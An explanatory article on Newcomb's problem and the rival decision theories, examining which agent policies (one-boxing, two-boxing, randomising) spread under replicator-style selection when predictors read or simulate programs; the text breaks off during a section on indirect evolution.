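# Newcomb's problem under selection: when artificial agents that choose simply or at random outlast agents that reason strategically

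## Newcomb's problem, the rival decision theories and selection

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. An agent can take one box or two, and the amount of money in the boxes depends on an earlier prediction of its choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Philosophers still disagree about the answer; in a 2020 survey of the profession, 39% preferred to take both boxes and 31% preferred to take one.

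When the agents are computer programs, their payoffs can also affect which kinds of program are still running later, because people copy programs that do well, delete those that do badly and adjust others after each success or failure. An agent that chooses at random might therefore outlast one whose reasoning leads it to a poorer result.

### The two boxes

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and guessed what it would do. If the predictor expected one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it expected two-boxing, it left that box empty. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. The agent knows all of this and that the predictor is usually right, but does not know what the predictor guessed.

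| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

M is the large prize, K is the small prize, and p is the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the prediction matches the choice.

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions for a situation to count as Newcomb's problem. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. The predictor's accuracy, p, is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent cares only about the money from this one round. Given the agent's choice, nothing it privately knows should change its confidence that the prediction is correct. This last condition fails easily, as in a story Neal discusses where the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is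 a graduate student in philosophy. She is one, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, so she may as well take the $1,000.

The argument for two-boxing compares the payoffs in each column of the table. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not there, taking both yields $1,000 instead of $0. Two-boxing is therefore the dominant option, meaning that it pays more in either case.

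The argument for one-boxing looks at what each kind of chooser tends to walk away with. A one-boxer finds the million whenever the predictor was right, and so earns pM on average. A two-boxer finds it only when the predictor was wrong, but always has the small prize, and so earns (1 − p)M + K. One-boxers therefore earn more on average when

pM > (1 − p)M + K

which rearranges to

p > 1/2 + K/(2M).

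With the standard prizes, the threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough for one-boxers to earn more on average. This surprises people who have only seen the problem with a near-infallible predictor. Neal calculates that at an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Shrinking the large prize to ten times the small one raises the threshold only to 0.55.

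Opinions about what to choose change with the predictor's accuracy, even when one-boxing still has the higher average payoff. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time, although one-boxers would then average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. Neal, who defends two-boxing, thinks many people would still take only one box.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. If it is right about one-boxers with probability p₁ and about two-boxers with probability p₂, one-boxers earn more on average when p₁ + p₂ exceeds 1 + K/M, or 1.001. A predictor that expects everyone to one-box has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. Its overall record can be excellent if most people one-box, but two-boxers still earn exactly $1,000 more than one-boxers because it cannot tell the two groups apart.

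### Three rules for choosing

In each of the three decision theories relevant here, the agent takes the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities the agent uses.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) calculates the expected payoff of an act A as the sum, over states of the world S, of P(S | A) times the payoff of doing A in S, where P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. In Newcomb's problem this yields the two averages above, so an agent that follows EDT takes one box whenever p is above 0.5005. A small exception is an agent already certain that it will two-box, which takes both boxes because it cannot calculate a probability given one-boxing.

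Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed whatever the act cannot cause. In David Lewis's version, one of several described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the value of an act A is the sum over D of P(D) times the payoff of doing A if D is true. Each D is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now, and P(D) does not vary with the act. Let c be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing then has a value of cM and two-boxing cM + K, so an agent that follows CDT takes both boxes whatever c is.

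According to CDT, dominance reasoning is sound only when the act has no influence on which state of the world is actual. The same encyclopedia entry describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he will pass and wasted effort if he will fail, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying helps to cause the pass. In Newcomb's problem the act has no such influence, so CDT accepts the dominance reasoning there.

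The newest of the three is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Formally, it maximises the expected payoff after an intervention that sets the variable for "what this procedure outputs, given these beliefs and observations", whereas CDT intervenes only on the physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which return the same sum although neither causes the other's answer. So if the procedure outputs "one box", the prediction very probably matches. At an accuracy of 0.99, the agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one.

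EDT and FDT agree here but disagree in the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An agent that follows EDT refrains from smoking, since smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Agents that follow CDT or FDT smoke. The lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so under FDT its correlation with smoking is merely statistical and no reason to refrain.

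FDT requires the agent to have a model of what depends on the output of its decision procedure, and its proponents Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for constructing one. The dependence is fairly clear when the predictor runs a copy of the agent's code. It is much less clear when the predictor relies on age and education, which makes FDT's verdict correspondingly less certain.

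### Acts and policies

The predictor fills the box before the agent acts, so it can respond only to existing facts about the agent, such as its source code, record or habits. We can model these as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each act in each situation. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of one-boxing, q, fully describes the policy. A committed one-boxer has q = 1, a committed two-boxer has q = 0, and a coin-flipper has q = 1/2.

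Let f(q) be the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box for an agent with one-boxing probability q. The agent gets the million whenever the box is full, whichever act it performs, and gets the small prize only when it two-boxes. The average payoff of the policy is therefore

V(q) = f(q)M + (1 − q)K.

Setting q to 1 and to 0, with f(1) = p and f(0) = 1 − p, brings back the two averages from before.

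This formula shows the argument for each side of the dispute. Once the box is closed, f(q) is fixed, so an agent that can still lower its chance of one-boxing gains by doing so, which is the case for the dominant act. But with a good predictor, an agent that had a lower q all along would have faced a lower f(q), and would have lost far more on the first term than it gained on the second.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such a theorist may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the moment comes. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly observe that an agent that follows CDT would readily bind itself to one-boxing if the commitment took effect before the prediction. So when p is above the threshold, the theories agree on which of the two fixed policies to choose before the prediction,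 but disagree about which act is rational after it.

Selection here means any process that makes policies more or less common according to their payoffs. A policy that earns money spreads or persists even if a philosopher would call each of its acts a mistake. Whether the richer agent is therefore more rational is a separate dispute.

Selection can work by copying. Each agent leaves copies in proportion to its payoff, so a policy that earns twice as much leaves twice as many copies.

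Selection can also work by removing every agent whose payoff falls below some bar and keeping the rest. The average payoff can then mislead about which policy's agents are more likely to survive. Suppose one policy always earns 10, and another earns 0 or 30 with equal chance. The second has the higher average, 15, but a bar at 5 removes half of the agents that follow it and none that follow the first.

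There may also be only one agent, which changes after each reward. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training programs by trial and error, an act becomes more probable after it earns a high reward. Other acts in the same policy then become less probable, and q itself changes, although no agent dies or multiplies.

### The replicator equation

The standard model of copying is the replicator equation. In the discrete form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives, a type's share in the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the population. With two types, let x be the share of the first, and let W₁ and W₂ be their fitnesses, meaning their payoffs counted in offspring. Then

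x′ = xW₁ / W̄, where W̄ = xW₁ + (1 − x)W₂.

A type that does better than average grows, and a type that does worse shrinks.

The encyclopedia's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that members of a large population are paired at random, and that 90% of them start as cooperators. Cooperators then average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and defectors average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population average is 2.89, so the cooperators' share falls to 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84%. Over the next four generations it falls to 75%, 63%, 48% and 31%, and it keeps falling towards zero. The average payoff also falls,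 from 2.89 towards 1. Copying by payoff favours whichever type does better than its neighbours at the time, and this can leave everyone with a lower payoff.

Two-boxing, the dominant act, also spreads in Newcomb's problem if a lottery replaces the predictor. If the lottery fills the opaque box half the time, regardless of who will open it, one-boxers average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000. The ratio of two-boxers to one-boxers then grows by a factor of 1.002 per generation, so two-boxers who start at half of the population need about 2,300 generations to reach 99%. If the lottery fills the box only 1% of the time, the averages are $10,000 and $11,000, and two-boxers reach 99% in 49 generations.

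Defection and two-boxing spread because both types face the same odds. Random pairing gives cooperators and defectors the same mix of opponents, and the lottery gives one-boxers and two-boxers the same chance of a full box. A predictor removes this equality by making one-boxers more likely to get a full box.

The word "dominated" also has different meanings in decision theory and evolutionary game theory. In decision theory, one act dominates another if it pays more in every state of the world, such as "the box is full". In evolutionary game theory, as *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) defines it, one type strictly dominates another if it earns more at every possible mix of the population. Under the replicator dynamics, strictly dominated types always die out if every type is present at the start. But this result does not support two-boxing. When the predictor's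 accuracy is above 0.5005, two-boxers earn less than one-boxers at every mix, even though two-boxing is the dominant act.

The theorem does not hold for every rule of reproduction either. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* also gives examples in which agents copy one another by other rules, such as imitating those who succeed, and a strictly dominated type survives indefinitely. According to *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (2011), even the replicator equation, when run in discrete generations, does not always eliminate a fixed strategy that is dominated only by a random mixture of other strategies. Which agents outlast others therefore depends on the rule of reproduction as well as on payoffs.

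### Two meanings of "random choice wins"

A coin-flipper that finds the opaque box full half the time averages $500,500. With a 99% accurate predictor, two-boxers average $11,000 and one-boxers average $990,000, so the coin-flipper earns far more than two-boxers but much less than one-boxers. The claim that random choice wins under selection therefore covers two questions, whether it beats two-boxing and whether it beats one-boxing, and the answers can differ.

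One question is whether an agent that randomises, taking only one box with probability q strictly between 0 and 1, outlasts agents that reason from dominance and always take both boxes. Where average payoff V decides survival, this requires V(q) > V(0).

The other question is whether it outlasts every agent whose choice is fixed, including the constant one-boxer. This requires V(q) to exceed both V(0) and V(1).

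## How the payoffs of artificial agents can come to depend on predictions of them

A program's payoff usually depends on what it does. A trading program, for example, makes a profit when it trades well, so a company that keeps its most profitable programs selects for good trading. For selection to involve Newcomb's problem, part of the payoff must depend on what someone expected the program to do.

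Suppose a company rents out trading agents. A client gives each agent a small trial account and, before trading starts, opens a large account for the agent only if it expects the agent to be honest. Each large account brings the company M. Any agent can skim K from its trial account, and the client will discover the theft too late to recover the money or close the large account. At the end of the month, the company copies the agents that brought in the most and deletes the others. The payoffs are exactly those of Newcomb's problem, with honesty as one-boxing and skimming as two-boxing.

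### Conditions for a Newcomb problem under selection

This is a Newcomb problem because the client decides before the agent acts, and the decision depends on the agent's policy but is not caused by the act. Two hypothetical changes test for this. Rewriting the agent's policy before the client inspected it would have changed the agent's chance of a large account, whereas a fault that changed only the act, after the inspection, would have left the large account as it was. In terms of the prediction function, f(q) must vary with q, but changing the act alone must not change the contents of the box.

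A commission on profits fails this test because changing the agent's trades changes the commission. A lottery that assigns large accounts at random also fails, because rewriting the agent's policy doesn't change the odds.

Selection also requires agents with different policies. If every agent is honest, the company has nothing to select, however good the client's predictions are. Neal similarly requires the human version to include some participants who take one box and some who take both. Perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, so predicting it would be trivial.

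However, selection does not require the agents to believe anything. Philosophers care what a participant believes about the predictor because they want to know what she should choose. A company may choose which agents to copy only by their earnings, and even a two-line script with no beliefs can be written to take one box.

An agent's beliefs can even favour one choice while the payoffs favour the other, as in what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor estimates what share of a population would take one box, and fills everyone's opaque box if that share is above half. Participants learn only that the share is either 80% or 20%. If a participant thinks both equally likely and sees herself as typical, taking one box should make her 80% confident that most people do the same and that her opaque box is full, while taking both should make her 80% confident that it is empty.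 To her this looks like Newcomb's problem with a predictor of accuracy 0.8, and EDT seems to recommend one-boxing. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with K more than one-boxers. Selection within that population would therefore favour two-boxing, as it does under a lottery.

### What different predictors track

A predictor can predict an agent's policy or the act that the agent will perform. The two predictions are equivalent for an agent that always does the same thing, but they differ for an agent that randomises, since a predictor can know that the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin without knowing how the coin will land.

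One way to predict a program is to read its code. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine charitable funds that use open-source AI because their donors demand transparency, so the funds can also read each other's programs. If a program takes one box with probability 0.7, someone who reads its code learns that probability but not the result of the draw. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, consider this the realistic case for AI, because a program can act at least pseudo-randomly even though its source code reveals the probabilities.

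A predictor may not be able to extract exact probabilities from an agent's code, but Bell and colleagues point out that it can always run the program many times and count how often it one-boxes. If the agent one-boxes with probability 0.7, an estimate from 100 independent runs falls within about 0.09 of that value 95% of the time.

A predictor can also run a copy of the agent in the situation the agent is about to face. If the agent chooses at random, the result depends on where its random numbers come from. Most programs compute them from a stored starting value. If the predictor copies that value too, the copy makes the same "random" choice as the original, so the prediction tracks the agent's act. If the copy draws fresh random numbers, its choice is only one sample from the agent's policy. When the agent decides by flipping a fair coin, the first method is always right, while a single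 fresh sample is right half the time.

Copying can fail if the agent examines the predictor in return. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish. They describe a program by Oesterheld that avoids this in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates outright with a probability of 1%, and otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When it meets itself, each simulation starts another, but every level has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends after 100 levels on average. The same design would work as a predictor in Newcomb's problem, with "fill the box" in place of "cooperate". Against an agent that does not examine the predictor, it would fill the box with probability

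f(q) = 0.01 + 0.99q.

Other predictors may use only an agent's type, such as its version number or the company that made it, without looking inside the agent. A client might open large accounts for every agent of version 4 because version 4 has a good reputation. This prediction is accurate only as long as agents with the same label behave alike, and an altered copy that skims will still get a large account if it keeps the label. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that uses a much stricter test of type, cooperating only with an opponent whose code is identical to its own. That test rules out altered copies, but it also rules out a harmless program with one different line.

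The remaining method is to gather statistics on how similar agents have behaved. These are evidence about the present agent's policy only if similar agents have similar policies. Neal describes how such a predictor could work with people, by sorting participants into categories and estimating the share of one-boxers in each. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. Predicting the majority choice in each category gives an accuracy of 73% for one-boxers and 89% for two-boxers. To make the two accuracies equal, the predictor must sometimes randomise. If it always predicts one-boxing in the smaller category and predicts it with probability 0.139 in the larger, it is right about each group 77% of the time.

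With M and K at their usual values, we can work out what this predictor does to payoffs:

| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger category | about $139,000 | about $140,000 |
| Smaller category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Whole population | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

Two-boxers earn $1,000 more within each category, but one-boxers earn far more overall because more of them belong to the category that the predictor favours. Switching an agent from one-boxing to two-boxing therefore raises its payoff if the agent stays in the same category. Within a category, the contents of the box do not depend on the agent's policy, so the condition for a Newcomb problem under selection fails. Which policy spreads depends on whether new variants stay in their parents' category and on how quickly the predictor revises its estimates.

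### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues give a general model of environments that respond to policies. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent performs an act from a set A in each state from a set S. The current state and the act determine, possibly with some randomness, the next state through a rule T and the reward through a rule R. A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight.

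In a Newcomblike decision process, the next state and the reward also depend on the agent's policy, π. If the agent performs act a in state s, the next state, s′, is T(s, a, π) and the reward is R(s, a, s′, π). Two agents with different policies can therefore perform the same act in the same state and receive different rewards. T and R are defined even for acts that the policy never performs, so the model can represent a hypothetical change to the act with the policy held fixed, or to the policy with the act held fixed.

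Newcomb's problem is a process with a single state. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, M is 10, K is 5 and f(q) = q, so the average payoff of a policy is

10q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 5q,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's act with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent those versions, because each act then has a fixed average reward. The reward must also depend on π when the predictor can predict the agent's probabilities but not which act it will draw.

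Their main example is a self-driving car that should arrive quickly and avoid collisions. Suppose its makers test a careful driving style and a more aggressive one by letting the car choose between them at random each day. Other drivers do not know which style the car has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The car is slower on careful days but has fewer accidents, and the makers judge that the added safety is worth the delay.

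They then release a large fleet that always drives carefully. Other drivers read about these cars or meet them often, and learn that the cars rarely take risks. Some drivers begin to cut in front of them or refuse to give way. Journeys now take much longer than they did on the careful days of the test, and part of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers do bully cautious self-driving cars in this way.

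Giving way in traffic corresponds to two-boxing, because it is the better act on any particular day. The rewards from the one-state version show how the test misleads. Let q be the probability that the car drives assertively. Other drivers show it a courtesy worth 10 with probability q, and driving carefully adds 5. During the test, q is 1/2, so assertive days average 5 and careful days average 10. The makers correctly conclude that careful driving is worth 5 more on any given day. But a fleet that always drives carefully averages only 5, compared with 7.5 for the car over the whole test and 10 for a fleet that always drives assertively. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a large effect on the road.

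The human drivers in this example need not respond sensibly to the car's policy. They may reason badly about rare and serious crashes, or have an oversimplified picture of how the car behaves. Bell and colleagues distinguish their model, the Newcomblike decision process, from a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other replies with whatever is best for itself. Their model allows any response to the policy. The model does not specify how the other drivers came to know the policy, which matters for whether the car's situation is really a Newcomb problem.

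Bell and colleagues believe that such dependence is common wherever AI systems deal with people or other AI systems, but that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of what happens around a self-driving car depends on what the car does at that moment. In another of their examples, someone who wants to watch a cat video may skip it because she expects the recommendation system to suggest many more. The success of one recommendation therefore depends partly on the system's general policy.

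### The dispute over whether real cases exist

Several philosophers have doubted that anyone could face Newcomb's problem. Neal quotes J. L. Mackie, who wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation meets everything the problem naturally seems to require. Arif Ahmed wrote in 2014 that even the version with a 90% accurate predictor is science fiction and that no real person will ever face it. José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2018 that none of the real-life cases proposed by then was genuine. He challenged his opponents to describe a genuine one fully and to explain how a rational person in it could come to hold the probabilities that the problem requires.

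Neal answers the challenge with his predictor that sorts people into categories. Asking people what they would do does not reliably estimate the share of one-boxers, because they may behave differently when the money is real. An unscrupulous predictor could instead tell a sample of people that its accuracy is, for example, 0.7, bribe others to vouch for this, and watch what the sample does. If the results do not allow predictions that accurate, it tries again with new people and a lower figure until the claimed accuracy matches what it can achieve. From then on, it can tell participants the truth.

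Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million categories, too many to estimate one by one. But a model that includes only the separate effect of each attribute and the interactions between pairs of attributes needs just 231 parameters.

An experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) suggests that choices of this kind are somewhat predictable. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers to prisoner's dilemma questions, and 65% of them took one box. No such program existed, but the researchers later found a simple rule based on the earlier answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal notes, these figures are probably too high because the researchers chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people.

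It is harder to make participants believe that the predictor's accuracy applies to them personally. Suppose the accuracy is 0.7, and a participant knows that she belongs to the fifth of the population with some trait that the predictor does not record. In one of Neal's models, she should be only 56% confident that the prediction matches her choice. EDT would still recommend one box, since it does so above 0.5005. Neal suggests that the predictor could reduce the problem by keeping its categories secret. He admits that nobody is likely to carry out such a scheme, and claims only that we can easily imagine one with no fantastic elements.

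Bermúdez's challenge is mostly about these beliefs, but selection does not depend on them. It is enough for the predictor to be right sufficiently often about agents with different policies. Neal thinks this is almost certainly achievable even with people. It is easier with software, because the predictor may be able to inspect or run the participant.

Neal argues that predicting a person's choice with an accuracy of 0.9999 would require a detailed simulation of their thoughts, because the choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil lead breaks. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a human being, and nobody knows whether a good enough copy is possible. But digital computers are designed so that people can copy their contents exactly. If an AI participant receives no input from outside its artificial surroundings, a predictor can run a duplicate on a faster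 machine and learn its choice in advance. Neal does not count this as the standard Newcomb problem, which concerns human beings, and he doubts that the right choice for an AI must also be the right choice for a person.

Simulation can also change what CDT recommends. Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation is conscious and cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the original. He also assumes that it cares about what the original receives. A participant who knows all this should think it equally likely that she is either one. If she is the original, taking one box costs her K. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put M in the original's box. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

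M/2 − K/2 = $499,500,

so CDT recommends it. The payoffs still meet the conditions for a Newcomb problem under selection, because changing only the original's act would not change what is in its box. But an experimenter who sets up such a population cannot assume that agents that follow CDT will be the two-boxers.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, make a different objection, which is that the problem is underspecified. Let y be the agent's choice and g the prediction. The probability of a particular pair of choice and prediction can be written in two ways:

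P(y, g) = P(g | y)P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g)P(g)

According to Wolpert and Benford, one-boxers have the first equation in mind, where the predictor fixes its accuracy, P(g | y), and the agent fixes the probability of each choice, P(y). Two-boxers have the second in mind, where the predictor fixes P(g) and the agent fixes P(y | g). The agent does not know the prediction, so P(y | g) must be the same for both predictions.

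These descriptions conflict unless the agent is certain to make one particular choice. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.9 and the agent flips a fair coin. When the predictor expects the agent to take one box, the agent does so 90% of the time on the one-boxers' description but 50% of the time on the two-boxers'. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the two sides are playing different games and that each is right about its own.

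Neal replies that the two-boxers' description, as Wolpert and Benford present it, leaves out the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. If the prediction is statistically independent of the choice, the predictor has no skill. Two-boxers need only the absence of a causal connection, not statistical independence, and a prediction can be correlated with a choice that has no influence on it.

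In a population of programs, the correlation that one-boxers point to can exist across the population while the independence that two-boxers point to holds within each policy. This is possible because an agent's policy influences both its choice and the prediction. In an example that Neal uses for another purpose, half of the agents take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart and fills the box only for the first. Over the whole population, the box is full in 80% of the cases in which an agent takes one box and in 20% of the cases in which it takes both. But for any single agent, the outcome of its random draw doesn't affect whether its box is full.

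Wolpert and Benford are right, however, that the predictor's accuracy does not depend on the predictor alone. If all of these agents switched to flipping a fair coin, even a predictor with complete information about their policies would be right only half the time. An accuracy such as 0.9 therefore describes a predictor together with a particular population, and can change as selection changes the population.

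Maitzen and Wilson argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that the circumstances supposed to define Newcomb's problem generate a regress, so the problem is ill-formed and has no solution. Even if they are right about the philosophical problem, a predictor that reads or runs a simple program and then fills a box will finish, and the program will get its payoff.

### Repeated play and lineages

Selection takes many rounds, and repetition may remove the difficulty in Newcomb's problem. Schmidt-Petri's *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005) starts from David Lewis's observation that Newcomb's problem can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma in which taking one box corresponds to cooperating. Schmidt-Petri then uses results from game theory to argue that an agent should take both boxes if it plays once, as causal decision theorists hold, but only one if the game is repeated indefinitely.

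An act can influence later predictions. Suppose the predictor always expects an agent to do what it did last time, and a reward in the next round is worth γ times as much to the agent as the same reward now. Taking both boxes gains K now and costs M in the next round, so taking one box is better when γM > K, or γ > 0.001 with the usual prizes. An agent that follows CDT will therefore take one box unless it cares almost nothing about the future. It does so because its choice affects the next prediction, just as a shopkeeper might stay honest to keep her customers.

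If selection always worked like this, we would learn nothing about Newcomb's problem from it. Neal's condition that only the money from one round matters excludes such cases, and probably means that nobody can take part more than once. Mackie also considered repeated play and thought it contrary to the spirit of the problem.

Selection can run for many rounds of Newcomb's problem even though each agent plays only one. A lineage is a series of agents, each a copy, perhaps slightly altered, of the one before. Each member meets the predictor once, collects its payoff, and leaves copies in proportion to that payoff. No member can gain from a good reputation, because it never meets the predictor again. Its act affects how many copies it leaves, but not what the predictor has already put in its box.

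This arrangement is ordinary for software, though it would be strange for people. As Conitzer and Oesterheld observe, people routinely copy programs, and different users may run copies or near-copies of the same agent. A company can also restore an agent to an earlier saved state before each encounter, so that it doesn't remember the previous ones. If the predictor keeps no record of them either, a thousand such encounters are equivalent to a thousand copies of the agent each playing once.

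Whether an agent's theft affects how its descendants are treated depends on how the predictor learns about the lineage. In the trading example, if the client reads the code of every new agent, an ancestor's theft doesn't affect how the client treats its descendants, though they may have inherited the code that caused it. If the client instead consults a record of past thefts by agents of the same family, each theft lowers the chance that later members will get a large account. An agent that cares only about its own payoff still faces Newcomb's problem, since it will be gone before the record matters. But an agent that cares about its copies has a causal reason to be honest, so one-boxing may be rational for it under CDT.

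The self-driving cars are a case of this second kind, because other drivers learn the fleet's policy largely from what the cars have done. One car's behaviour on one day has almost no effect on the reputation of a large fleet, so other drivers' treatment of that car is practically fixed in advance. For the manufacturer, which chooses how every car will drive for years, the reputation is an ordinary consequence of its decision. The situation is therefore a Newcomb problem for the single car but not for the manufacturer.

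An agent that learns by trial and error is harder to classify, because it meets the predictor many times and changes after each reward. If the predictor uses the agent's past acts, the agent is playing the repeated game. If the predictor uses only the agent's current policy, an act can influence later predictions only through what the agent learns from the reward. A learning method that credits each reward to the latest act ignores that influence, so the agent may learn as if each round were the only one.

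## Which types spread when a predictor sets the payoffs

In a simple model, each agent in a very large population faces Newcomb's problem once and then leaves copies in proportion to its winnings. Some agents always take one box, some always take both, and some toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor is right with probability 0.9 whichever choice an agent makes, the prizes are the usual ones, and every copy inherits its parent's type.

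### One-boxers, two-boxers and coin-flippers

At this accuracy, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. A coin-flipper does as well as a one-boxer when it takes one box and as well as a two-boxer when it takes both, so it averages $500,500.

Suppose 98% of the population are two-boxers at the start, 1% are one-boxers and 1% are coin-flippers. The average payoff is then

0.01 × 900,000 + 0.98 × 101,000 + 0.01 × 500,500 = $112,985.

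Under the replicator equation, the share of one-boxers is therefore about 8 times as large in the next generation and the share of coin-flippers 4.4 times as large, while the share of two-boxers falls by about a tenth.

| Generation | One-boxers | Coin-flippers | Two-boxers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% | $113,000 |
| 1 | 8.0% | 4.4% | 87.6% | $182,000 |
| 2 | 39.3% | 12.2% | 48.5% | $464,000 |
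| 3 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 10.6% | $763,000 |
| 4 | 90.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | $854,000 |

The share of coin-flippers grows for three generations because two-boxers keep the average payoff below $500,500, so a coin-flipper does better than most of its neighbours. By generation 3 the average is above $500,500, and the share of coin-flippers starts to fall. It drops below its original 1% in generation 8.

If the population contains no one-boxers, coin-flippers, who choose at random, displace two-boxers. Starting from 1% coin-flippers and 99% two-boxers, the coin-flippers' share rises to 5%, 20%, 55% and 86% over four generations and passes 99% in the sixth. But if a mutation then introduced one-boxers, they would outnumber the coin-flippers after 12 generations, even if they began as 0.1% of the population.

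The coin-flipper's middle position does not depend on these particular numbers. When the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, a policy that takes one box with probability q averages

V(q) = q × pM + (1 − q) × [(1 − p)M + K].

This is a weighted average of what one-boxers and two-boxers earn. For the coin-flipper, q is 1/2 and the formula reduces to

V(1/2) = (M + K)/2.

The accuracy p cancels out, so a coin-flipper averages $500,500 however good or bad the predictor is. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the one-boxers' average by $10,000 and lowers the two-boxers' by the same amount, so the mean of the two doesn't change. A randomising policy's average payoff is a weighted average of the two fixed policies' payoffs, so it can't beat both of them against such a predictor.

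A predictor can be right about a coin toss 90% of the time if it copies the agent's stored random seed in 80% of cases and guesses at random in the rest. Another predictor might run the agent with fresh random numbers and misread the result one time in ten. Both predictors fill half of the coin-flipper's boxes, so its average payoff is the same with either. Other predictors fill fewer or more of a randomising agent's boxes, which can change the ranking of agent types.

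In a small population, luck matters too. If there are only 100 agents, the initial 1% of one-boxers is a single agent. It has a 10% chance of finding the box empty, earning nothing and leaving no copies. The lone coin-flipper finds a full box half the time. So in about one such population in twenty, the one-boxer's line ends immediately while the coin-flipper's line grows. The replicator equation leaves out these chance events because it tracks averages in a very large population.

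### Types that choose by their own rules

The three types above have fixed habits, but the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about how to reason. Economists can study the evolution of reasoning or preferences with the indirect-evolution approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. In this approach, each type has its own preferences or way of calculating, and each agent chooses whatever is best by that standard. But the number of copies an agent leaves depends on its material payoff, such as money or offspring. Selection therefore acts on the rule of choice only indirectly, through the payoffs from the choices the rule produces.

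For example, suppose a proposer can offer a responder either $5 or $1 out of $10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Some responders care only about money and accept $1. Others resent unfairness enough to refuse $1. A proposer who can tell them apart offers $5 to the resentful responders and $1 to the others. The resentful responders earn five times as much and spread, even though refusing $1 would always cost them money. They rarely have to refuse, because the proposer reacts to their type before they act.

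One-boxing can be advantageous for the same reason. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner 2001; journal version 2003) applies the method to a version of the problem in which the predictors are also players. Predictors from one population meet predictees from another at random. A predictor can observe a predictee's type and use it to predict the predictee's choice.

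Both types of predictee maximise expected utility, but they calculate it differently. Some follow what Albert and Heiner call the Backtracking Principle, which takes the agent's own predictability into account. They reason that the opaque box would be empty if they were going to take both boxes, so they take only the opaque one. The others follow the Disconnection Principle and take both boxes, because they ignore their predictability, much as a CDT agent holds the contents of the box fixed.

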